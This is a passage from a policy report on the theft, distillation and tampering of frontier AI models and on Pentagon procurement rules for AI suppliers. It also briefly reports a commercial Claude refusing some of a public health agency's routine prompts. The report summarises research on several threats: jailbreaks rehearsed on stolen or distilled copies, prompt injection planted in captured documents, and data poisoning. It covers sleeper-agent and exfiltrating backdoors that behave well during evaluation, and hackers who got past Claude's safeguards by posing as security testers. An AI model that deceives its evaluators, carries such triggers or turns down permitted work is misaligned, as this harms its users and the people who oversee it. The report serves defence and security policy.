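China's Foreign Ministry credited the country's progress to technological self-reliance, as Beijing had when the White House first made the accusation in April. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that the ministry had not rebutted the specific allegations, and that none of the six companies was known at the time to have done so. DeepSeek could easily have rebutted the errors in its entry. In 2025, it had denied to the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. It acknowledged that its training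 data, like most developers', included web pages that may have contained other models' answers.

### What Washington has done

In April 2026, a White House memo accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Lawfare. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, promised to share intelligence with American developers. He also argued that models built on such "fragile foundations" might be unreliable, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they threaten America's lead.

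Diplomats and legislators took up the issue within days. The State Department told its posts around the world to raise it with foreign governments, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act as part of a package of export-control bills, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*. To become law, the bill would still need to pass both chambers and be signed by the president. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered government agencies to work with private companies against malicious distillation, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

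American industry was divided. On 24 July Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, which hosts open models. The signatories asked policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised copying, and to address such copying with targeted legal and commercial measures. Some of the signatories have a commercial interest in open models, since Nvidia sells chips to those who run them and Meta has published many of its own. However, the agencies draw the same distinction.

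Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, but as of mid-October the Commerce Department had not added any Chinese developer to its Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). American suppliers need a licence to export to companies on that list. Zhipu has been on it since January 2025, but the department's stated reason was the company's help with China's military modernisation. The sanctions that followed Ding's case in October 2026 concerned trade secrets.

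The strongest measure so far restricts Chinese developers' access to advanced American chips, which they had been renting in data centres outside China. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. At the same time, American developers were cutting off Chinese companies' access to their models, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*.

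Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), it expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If that estimate is right, answers from American models cannot replace large amounts of computing power, which is further reason to doubt that copying alone is the core of Moonshot's strategy. The rule may also make copying more tempting because, as CNAS points out, answers from Claude are produced on American chips and leave a company's own chips free for other work.

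### Russia, Iran and North Korea

There is far less evidence about other hostile states. OpenAI told the House in February that most of the copying attempts it saw came from China, with occasional traces from Russia, according to Caixin Global. OpenAI did not link those traces to the Russian government. All six companies in the advisory are Chinese, and the developers have not publicly named any Iranian or North Korean actor when accusing others of copying their models.

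These countries have less to gain from distillation. A company needs many chips and skilled engineers to turn a rival model's answers into a competitive model, and all three countries are short of advanced chips. They can also download capable Chinese models for free. Stolen weights would be more useful to them because they need no further training. North Koreans have used false identities to get remote jobs at American technology companies, which is one possible route to stealing weights. No public case links any of these governments to the theft of a frontier model's weights.

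## What a stolen copy lets an adversary do to the military's own copy

A theft from an AI developer can hurt the military in three ways. The adversary may gain abilities that only American forces had. It may study its copy of a model to find inputs that make the military's copy fail. The intruder may also have been able to change files as well as copy them, and may have tampered with a model before it reached the Pentagon, which is the only one of the three harms that changes the product the military runs.

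### The loss of a military lead

Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that copying harms the armed forces even if nobody breaches their systems. The Pentagon builds its specialised systems on commercial models, so its advantage depends on American models staying ahead. If Chinese companies can distil a new model soon after its release, that advantage may disappear before the military finishes building the model into its own systems. Elbaum cites the Arena leaderboard, where the gap between the top American and Chinese models shrank from 17% in 2023 to 2.7% in the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index.

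American forces already use these models in combat. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that U.S. Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. An enemy with an equally good model could try to work at that speed, but it would also need the intelligence and software that Maven brings together.

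Elbaum argues that distillation probably explains much of China's progress, since its companies have so little computing power. Brookings makes the same argument more cautiously. One of Elbaum's examples exaggerates how much distillation saves. He compares the roughly $600 that Stanford researchers spent to make a model in 2023 with the $82,000 it cost to train Meta's Llama. But the researchers further trained Llama's finished weights on answers from an OpenAI model, so the $600 came on top of the $82,000.

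To protect the lead, Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon station liaisons inside the leading AI companies to learn what a model can do, months before its release. If the model could bring a large military advance, the government would negotiate a staggered release that gave it to the armed forces before the public. The National Security Council would provide the legal authority for the delay, and the Pentagon would pay the company an "overmatch premium" for its lost sales. A recent executive order already sets up voluntary early access for the government for up to 30 days. Elbaum also wants the military to train the models on fresh data from each theatre of operations, with automatic checks that an update hasn't broken something that used to work.

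A staggered release would probably delay distillation, as keeping the Mythos models off general sale seems to have done. Elbaum accepts that copying could begin within days of a public release. But developers release new models every four to six months, and he thinks the military would be moving on to the next one by the time copying finished. However, a model that only the American military could use would be an even more tempting target for spies seeking its weights.

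The quality of the model may also matter less than how quickly a military learns to use it, as The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warns that the Pentagon will hold itself back if it treats AI as needing more research before wide use. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, a few months' lead in model quality is worth less than Elbaum supposes, and China's armed forces may face the same obstacle.

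Losing its lead in AI harms the country, but that harm fits neither legal definition of a supply-chain risk well, because the military's own model still works as before. Excluding the supplier would deprive American forces of the model without removing the adversary's copy. Elbaum's own remedy is for the Pentagon to work more closely with the companies whose models China has copied.

### Rehearsing attacks on a copy

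Some inputs make a language model misbehave. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes for another user. An enemy unit might, for example, leave behind documents worded so that a model summarising captured papers leaves out a planned attack. With its own copy of the model, the enemy could test thousands of wordings in private, and the developer would have no logs to inspect or accounts to ban.

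An attacker can also practise on an unrelated model and hope the same input works on the target. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) measured how often this happens with prompt injections against models that grade other text. Injections developed on one open model worked on another 51% to 63% of the time, depending on the method, and on frontier models 22% to 35% of the time. An adversary therefore has some chance of success without stealing or distilling a model.

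The best evidence on what a real copy adds comes from Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*. They took eight open chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights and made five descendants of each, 40 in total, by training it further on different kinds of material, including mathematics and programming. They then looked for jailbreaks that would get the descendants to answer 100 harmful requests. The table averages their results over the eight families.

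| What the attacker has | Method | Average success against the descendants |
|---|---|---|
| The descendant's own weights | Two older methods | 50% and 60% |
| Only the parent's weights | The same two methods | 22% and 37% |
| Only the parent's weights | The team's new method | 76% |
| No weights | Three general-purpose methods | 6% to 17% |

The older methods succeeded considerably more often when the attacker had the exact weights. But the new method did better with only the parent's weights, and the attacker never saw any of the descendant's replies. A spy targeting a model inside a classified network would be in a similar position.

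Further training for government work would therefore not reliably protect the Pentagon's copy from someone who had stolen the commercial version. In one set of descendants, the new method succeeded 62% to 83% of the time after ordinary further training. Adding training on human preferences, which developers use to make models safer, lowered that only to between 54% and 76%. Specialised training can even create weaknesses. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) found that models were easier to jailbreak after further training on legal or cybersecurity text, although their general abilities hardly changed.

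An adversary can also practice jailbreaks on a distilled imitation. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open models on 10,329 jailbreak prompts and found that strong jailbreaks transferred more reliably between models that represent text internally in similar ways. To test whether distillation increases both similarity and transfer, the researchers trained each student model on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, using a student from a different model family. They also trained the student on its own refusals to preserve its safeguards. In all three pairs they tested, the student came to resemble its teacher more closely, and jailbreaks developed on the student then worked better on the teacher.

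The attacker never had to ask the teacher anything suspicious. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude are about 2,900 times the number of answers used in the experiment, but more answers might not have helped, because the student's resemblance to the teacher stopped growing early in training. There is no public sign that any of the Chinese companies used its student model this way. The experiments don't show how much worse an imitation is than the real weights, because Angell and colleagues used different models from Tan and colleagues and measured success differently.

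Someone with the weights may also find weaknesses that arose by accident. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report on a programme run by IARPA, the U.S. intelligence community's research agency. They found that models can learn false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker may be able to exploit these like a deliberate backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) argues that every trained neural network contains such backdoors, which an attacker only has to identify.

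All these experiments used models much smaller than today's frontier models, and most measured jailbreaks. For a soldier, a model that misreads an enemy document is a bigger problem than one that answers a forbidden question, but nobody has published comparable figures for such misreadings in a military system. The experiments still give good reason to think that a copy helps an attacker, and that an exact copy helps a lot.

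The attacker still has to get the input to the model. Elbaum writes that the Pentagon's copies of frontier models run on classified networks with no outside connection, so an enemy can't type in a prompt. It would have to plant text in something that American analysts will feed to the model, such as an intercepted message or a public web page, and it might never learn whether the text worked. If each passage independently had a 30% chance of working, ten passages would give a 97% chance that at least one worked. In practice, similar passages tend to fail together, and each failure gives the defender a chance to notice the attempt.

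The military can make a stolen copy less useful for practicing attacks. Angell and colleagues recommend separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs, because safeguards inside the weights remain vulnerable to this kind of attack. A thief who took only the weights could not practice against those filters. Analysts can also run important material through a second, unrelated model or read it themselves.

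A lawyer could argue that an enemy who feeds the model a crafted document is subverting the system's operation under section 3252. But if the possibility of such an attack were enough to disqualify a supplier, the military could not use any open-weight model, because every adversary can download an exact copy of one.

### Tampering and hidden behaviour

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two kinds of tampering. Sabotage makes a model perform worse, which ordinary performance tests should reveal. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker. For example, a subverted military drone could behave normally until its camera detects a certain marking on a vehicle, and then fail to engage that vehicle.

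An attacker outside the company can try to plant such a behaviour by putting poisoned text online. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch. The poisoned documents made the models write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

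Training on 100 poisoned documents did not work, but training on 250 did. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model, with 13 billion weights. A developer who checked a random sample of one document in a thousand would have a 78% chance of missing all 250.

Gibberish is easy to notice, so the team also tried subtler behaviours. One made a model switch from English to German. Another, planted during fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In each case the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. However, more training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the team did not test whether backdoors planted in the earliest stage of training would survive a developer's later safety training. The experiment shows that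 planting a crude behaviour takes little effort, but not that someone could plant a useful one in a finished frontier model.

An intruder inside the company has better options. One is to poison the fine-tuning data, which is mostly private and which Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet less strictly than text from the internet. In one experiment they cite, a language model used as a filter failed to remove the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. The intruder could also train a poisoned model elsewhere and replace the real model's weights with the poisoned ones.

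Researchers have already built models that hide fairly complex behaviour. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts how Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained "sleeper agents", models that were helpful during evaluation but turned harmful when the context suggested they were in real use. The cue could be as ordinary as the current year. *SilentCall* (2026) describes agents (models that can use software tools) with a similar backdoor. When the system date was in 2026, the agent secretly sent out data while showing the user its usual answer. On a network with no outside connection, such an agent couldn't send data out, but it could still do damage if it could alter files.

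A customer can also activate a backdoor by fine-tuning the model, according to work by Gloaguen and colleagues cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). Such a model could pass every test on delivery and become dangerous only after the Pentagon fine-tuned it for military use, so the Pentagon would need to test it again then.

There is little evidence of such attacks outside the laboratory. Reese and colleagues found no coordinated backdoor attacks on widely used AI systems, even after scanning models from public repositories. The closest known case may be Pliny the Liberator's text in DeepSeek R1's training data. They also cite a Chinese news report that an intern at ByteDance was accused of altering code to disrupt the company's model training. If the accusation is true, even a junior employee had enough access to tamper with a large developer's models.

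### How well tests find a planted behaviour

The IARPA programme produced 19,264 models for testing detectors, about half of them with backdoors. Some detectors look for statistical oddities in the weights. Others search for an input that makes the model behave strangely, and these generally did better as models grew.

In one round of tests on language models, the best detectors from four teams distinguished every poisoned model from every clean one, but every backdoor in that round worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and in the worst case the detectors did about as well as guessing. That is a problem for the military because an attacker may not need a reliable backdoor. If a model writes code for thousands of programs, a trigger that works one time in five could still leave many vulnerabilities.

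Microsoft has since built a scanner that reconstructs triggers without knowing in advance what they look like. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The tested models had at most 14 billion weights, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

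Investigators can learn something about a backdoor even if they don't find its exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a replication of the sleeper-agent experiment, in which the trigger was a tag containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment as the most likely triggers, although none of them set off the backdoor. Other researchers have trained simple detectors that use a model's internal activity to identify when it is about to misbehave. These did very well on sleeper agents in controlled tests, and a military network could run one continuously.

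All such methods may have a mathematical limit. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved that, for a large class of deep feedforward networks, whoever trains the model can plant backdoors that nobody can detect statistically, even with all the weights. These networks have a simpler design than frontier language models. The proof also assumes that the attacker trains the model, so it applies more directly to a dishonest supplier, or to an intruder with full control of training, than to someone who slips a few documents into the data.

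Backdoors are also difficult to remove. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, and ordinary safety training can hide a backdoor rather than eliminate it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that specialised training has weakened some backdoors even when the trigger was unknown. For a model with an important military job, restoring a version from before the intrusion would usually be safer than trying to repair the compromised one.

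A developer can record the state of its model at each stage of training by running the weights through a function that produces a short digital fingerprint, and signing the result. If someone later changes even one weight, the fingerprint no longer matches. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most promising defence against swapped weights. The Pentagon could compare the fingerprint of the model it receives with the one the developer signed. But a matching fingerprint doesn't show that the training data was clean, because the developer would sign a model poisoned during training just as it would sign any other.

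### Misuse without theft

A hostile state can also use an American model as a customer. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to help it try to hack into about 30 companies and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. It got round Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to work for a security company testing its clients' defences.

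In Anthropic's judgement, the case has a clearer link to the Chinese state than any of the distillation campaigns, but the hackers used Claude through the ordinary service and didn't need to steal or copy the model. That put American networks in danger but did not affect the model inside the Pentagon's network.

Anthropic noticed the hackers through their requests to its servers and then banned their accounts, so the same operation would have been harder to stop if they had run stolen weights on their own computers.

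### Three suppliers compared

Suppose three developers each install a model on a classified network in January and plan to deliver a successor in July. In April, a foreign intelligence service copies the first developer's weights. A foreign company distils the second developer's model through that developer's public service. An intruder gets into the systems that prepare training data for the third developer's July model.

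| | Weights copied | Model distilled | Training pipeline entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary gains | The full model, without its developer's controls | A different model with some of the same abilities | Perhaps nothing it can run |
| The January model | Unchanged, but the adversary can rehearse on an exact or closely related copy | Unchanged, and the adversary can rehearse on a rougher imitation | Unchanged |
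| The July model | Safe from tampering if the intruder could only read files, but may share weaknesses with the stolen one | Safe from tampering | May contain a backdoor |
| Useful response | Add outside filters, check whether the intruder could write files | Watch for copying of the next model | Hold back delivery, rebuild from clean data or an earlier version |

The developer whose weights were copied has suffered the largest loss, but the Pentagon can keep using the January model with extra precautions. If the July model is only a further-trained version of the stolen one, many of the same attacks may still work, so replacing the model would not be enough by itself. The Pentagon also needs to know whether the intruder could change files as well as read them. If so, or if the logs are inconclusive, the Pentagon should treat this developer's next model like the third developer's.

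Distillation gives the Pentagon the least reason to worry about its own copy, because the copier has had no chance to alter the January or July model.

The third developer may have lost no secrets at all, and a news report might call the incident minor. Yet its July model is the only one of the three that the Pentagon should refuse until someone has investigated. Suppose investigators put the chance that the intruder planted a backdoor at 20%, and then a scanner finds nothing. If the scanner catches 88% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did in its main test, the chance that the model has one falls to about 3%:

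(0.20 × 0.12) ÷ (0.20 × 0.12 + 0.80) ≈ 0.03

But a skilled intruder would design the backdoor to evade known scanners. If the scanner catches only 20% of such backdoors, a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor only to about 17%. Evidence that the intruder never reached the training data would be more useful than the scan.

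## What defence procurement rules require of AI suppliers

No single test establishes that a model is secure for military use. Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of Claude models for national-security customers, went through several kinds of approval: officials vetted the company for classified work, assessors examined the cloud services that would run the model, and testers tried out the model itself. None of these steps would show whether a foreign state could steal the weights from Anthropic's own systems. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to write security rules for AI suppliers covering theft and tampering, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published any by December 2026.

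### How the Pentagon approved Claude Gov

| Step | What it checks | Does it test the developer's defences against theft? |
|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | Whether the company is fit to handle classified information | Only where the company holds classified material |
| Personnel clearances | Whether individual employees are fit to handle it | No, though vetting may expose some disloyal insiders |
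| Cloud authorisation | The security of the service that runs the model | Only for the copy of the weights in that service |
| Tests by cloud companies and the Pentagon | Mainly how the model behaves | No |
| Deployment as a fixed copy | Nothing, but it removes the developer's access | No |

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets companies for the Pentagon, spent 18 months on Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. For such a clearance, investigators look at who owns and runs a company and whether a foreign government or investor could influence it. The company must also have a programme to detect insider threats, and employees who handle classified information need personal clearances. But developers train commercial models mostly without classified information, so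 an engineer could have access to a model's weights without a personal clearance.

In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, authorised Claude at FedRAMP High and at the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5. FedRAMP is the government's common approval scheme for cloud services. For the High level, assessors check roughly 400 security controls and try to break into the service. Impact Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information, such as export-controlled technical drawings, and Level 5 is for more sensitive unclassified material. Classified networks need separate approval.

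Assessors examine only the systems inside an agreed boundary. The servers that run the model for government users are inside it, so the authorisation is good evidence of how well the cloud service protects the weights it hosts. The computers on which the developer trained the model are normally outside it, but they may hold the same weights, and a thief could steal them from there if that were easier.

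When cloud companies and the Pentagon test a new Claude model, they give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. The tests could reveal that a model performs badly and might reveal a backdoor, but they can't reveal a theft, because stealing a model doesn't change its answers.

Anthropic has no access to the fixed copy, so it cannot see the prompts that military users send. The public version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a more limited monitor, which gives prompts a risk score but cannot block anything or report to Anthropic.

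This separation keeps an intruder at Anthropic away from the model the Pentagon is running, but it also prevents Anthropic from noticing if an enemy feeds that model crafted documents. Any newly discovered weakness would remain until the Pentagon approved a replacement. In the meantime, the Pentagon and its contractors would have to watch for attacks and guard their copy of the weights themselves.

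Each approval also applies to a particular product. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the U.S. public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The refusals were unrelated to how well Anthropic protected its systems, and could not have been predicted from an approval of Claude Gov, a separate product.

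### What section 1513 requires

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets U.S. defence policy. The fiscal year 2026 act became law on 18 December 2025, and its rules for AI suppliers are in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). A House draft of the fiscal year 2027 act has a different Section 1513, about autonomous weapons.

Section 1513 requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI the Pentagon acquires. The Secretary must also amend the Pentagon's procurement regulations, "or take other similar action", so that suppliers have to follow the framework.

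The framework must address these threats, among others:

- insiders in the Pentagon's own workforce
- weaknesses in the supply chain, such as counterfeit parts and poisoned data
- tampering by an adversary
- the "unintended exposure or theft" of AI systems or data.

It must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. Security must be proportional to the harm that stealing or tampering with the technology would cause.

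The insider threat on the list concerns the Pentagon's own employees. The list does not separately mention suppliers' employees who steal, such as Linwei Ding, an engineer who copied designs from Google. The list is not exhaustive, so the Pentagon could still write rules about suppliers' employees, and a standard against theft would be weak without them.

The law covers any AI system the Pentagon acquires, including the source code, weights, training data, development methods and evaluation software behind it. This would bring many of a developer's trade secrets under the rules, but only those connected to such a system. If a developer made a military model by further training a commercial one, stolen weights from the commercial model could help an attacker target the military one. The Pentagon would therefore have to decide whether the commercial model counts as an "associated component".

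Unauthorised distillation is probably outside the section, which does not mention it, because the copier takes nothing from the model the Pentagon acquired.

The rules would apply to any company with a Pentagon contract or other agreement to develop, deploy, store or host such technology, including developers, cloud companies and contractors that install models. A developer whose model reaches the Pentagon only through another contractor might have no agreement with the Pentagon, so the Pentagon would need to make contractors pass the requirements down to it.

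The strictest requirements apply to the most capable systems, which skilled attackers are most likely to want. These systems must have protection similar to that of the government's national security systems. This is demanding for a company that serves millions of customers from the same data centres, and it probably exceeds the security levels that developers now promise for their model weights.

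### The link to contractor certification

Congress wanted the Pentagon to build on existing standards where feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's scheme for checking contractors' computer security. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), section 1513 directs the Pentagon to put the new framework into both that scheme and the procurement regulations. The Pentagon has some room to do otherwise, because the section requires this only "to the maximum extent feasible".

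Contractors need a particular Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) level to win certain contracts. The level depends on the sensitivity of the government information they hold, according to the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer. Level 2, for controlled unclassified information, uses 110 requirements from the government publication NIST SP 800-171. JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* explains that contractors must also report cyber incidents, keep their CMMC status current and affirm their compliance every year.

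These rules protect the government's information, but a commercial model's weights are usually the developer's own. A developer could earn a certificate for the computers that hold Pentagon documents while keeping its weights on other machines that no assessor had examined. For section 1513 to make a difference, the Pentagon would have to extend CMMC to cover the weights and the systems used to train them. It would also have to add checks against tampering, because the 110 requirements are meant to keep information confidential.

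### What the Pentagon had done by December 2026

Section 1513 sets only one fixed deadline, which required the Pentagon to update the congressional defence committees on its progress within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The framework itself must include a timetable for implementation but has no due date, so the Pentagon could meet the deadline without having written any rules for suppliers.

Other sections of the same act set firmer deadlines. Section 1512 required a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days, according to GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?*. It also called for a review of how the Pentagon secures its AI, with findings due to Congress by 31 August, according to Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. Section 1533 gave the Pentagon until June to set up a team to assess AI models, according to WilmerHale's *What the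 NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). These sections mostly concern how the Pentagon chooses and protects its own systems.

Section 6601 requires the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by hostile states, according to Lawfare. The guidance may help developers, but they are not required to follow it.

On 13 July, the Pentagon's chief information officer suspended the move to Phase 2 of CMMC, which was due to begin on 10 November, according to a procurement memo from the Department of War (2026). Phase 2 would have required many contractors to have an outside assessor confirm their security instead of assessing it themselves. The chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said in August that the duty to protect federal data "never went away", according to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026). The pause still weakens a scheme that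 Congress wanted to use for AI, because buyers have trouble checking a developer's own assessment.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027 was not yet law in early December 2026. By October, the House had passed one version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A new text dated 8 December, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes a pilot programme that would use automated tools to monitor the security of data in AI systems. The text would also write the Pentagon's research security programme into law.

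Earlier drafts contained other proposals. A House subcommittee's text from May, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would create a programme to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon, and a framework for approving and deploying new models faster. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed security standards for AI agents, which can act on a network as well as answer questions. These measures deal mainly with AI after it reaches the Pentagon, so they would do little to protect model weights held by developers.

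### Arguments over binding rules

The main argument for binding rules is that a buyer can't see a developer's internal security. Testing the model doesn't reveal it, and developers don't publish independent ratings of how well they protect their weights. They publish promises but can change them, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it excluded more kinds of insider from its security standard. A contract would make such changes harder and give the government a remedy against a supplier that misrepresented its security. The law firm Freshfields describes a steady series of settlements in 2025 with companies that had accepted cybersecurity requirements in government contracts without doing the work to meet them.

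A developer that considers only its own losses has too little reason to spend money on security. A stolen frontier model could help a hostile state's armed forces and hackers, and most of the resulting damage would fall on people other than the developer.

Opponents object that the rules cause delays and require spending on equipment and staff. Congress told the Pentagon to weigh the harm of slowing AI development against the security benefits. The White House has also been wary of burdening developers. After industry complaints, it dropped a draft executive order seeking 90 days of early access to new models and settled for 30 days in June 2026, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Supporters can reply that section 1513 limits the strictest rules to the most capable systems and calls for requirements tailored to what each supplier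 does.

High costs could also leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. If meeting the rules cost more than that, a developer considering only its defence income would have reason to stop supplying the Pentagon. But better security also protects the developer's commercial business, so defence contracts need not cover the full cost. Freshfields says that companies that invested early in meeting the Pentagon's existing cybersecurity rules gained an advantage over competitors. Smaller companies may need help, and the Senate committee proposed grants towards the cost of CMMC Level 2. Those grants would cover only a small part of the cost of the defences a frontier developer needs against a state.

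Suppliers can also reasonably complain about duplication. FedRAMP and CMMC both draw on standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so a supplier may have to prove similar things twice. Section 1513 is meant to avoid this by building on existing standards, and the Senate committee wants the military services to apply one process for approving systems. The Pentagon could accept evidence from one assessment in another, but it can't treat an existing certificate as proof that the model weights are safe, because the assessor may never have examined them.

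Procurement rules cannot protect America's lead in AI by themselves, because they apply only to companies that supply the Pentagon. A developer with no military customers may have weights that are just as valuable to China. A general law on the security of frontier models would cover both kinds of developer. Procurement rules are better suited to protecting the models the military receives.

### Approving the company as well as the product

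A model can pass every test even though its developer has poor security, and excellent security does not make a model reliable enough for military use, so the Pentagon needs evidence about both the model and the developer. The evidence about the developer has to stay current. A test result remains valid for a fixed copy of a model, but a developer's security can change whenever it hires an engineer, opens a data centre or changes its access rules.

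The Pentagon could check the next model it plans to receive without inspecting everything the developer does. It could ask who can change the weights and training data, who reviews those changes, and whether an unauthorised change would appear in the logs. It could also require a signed digital fingerprint of the finished model. These checks cost less than securing the whole company to the highest standard, and they address tampering, the main danger to the military's own copy.

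The Pentagon also needs to know when a supplier's security has been breached. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June 2026, would give developers that supply frontier models to the Pentagon 72 hours from discovery to report stolen weights, poisoned training data, or supply chain compromises that could affect the Pentagon's model. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model. In each report, developers would have to state, as far as they knew, whether anyone had accessed, copied or altered the weights, training data or code. The Pentagon could use this information to distinguish a loss of confidentiality from a loss of integrity, and to decide whether to hold back the next model.

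The bill has a gap for trade secrets. It covers the theft of weights by anyone, but it covers attempts to take other intellectual property only when a foreign adversary, or someone acting for one, is responsible. A case like Ding's might not qualify, since prosecutors did not prove that he was working for the Chinese government. A developer might also need months to find out who was behind a theft, but would have only 72 hours to report it.

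The Pentagon can also exclude a supplier by designating it a supply-chain risk. This is much blunter than asking for logs or delaying a delivery, and it does not improve the developer's security.

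## The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made one designation under section 3252 and another under section 4713, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. A judge in California set aside the section 3252 designation on 27 August, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation on 25 September.

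The Pentagon mainly feared that Anthropic might tamper with its own models. The California court's detailed account of the Pentagon's reasons does not mention a hostile state stealing Anthropic's technology.

### Two limits on the use of Claude

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the mass surveillance AI makes possible. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans.

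Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026, the day after Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese companies of using Claude's answers to copy it. Anthropic's head of policy attended, and the government does not dispute her account of the meeting. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said nothing about Anthropic's models being unsafe, insecure or open to compromise. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Using the Act would imply that Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with designating it a supply-chain risk.

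Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". He signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer soon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

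### The risks the Pentagon cited

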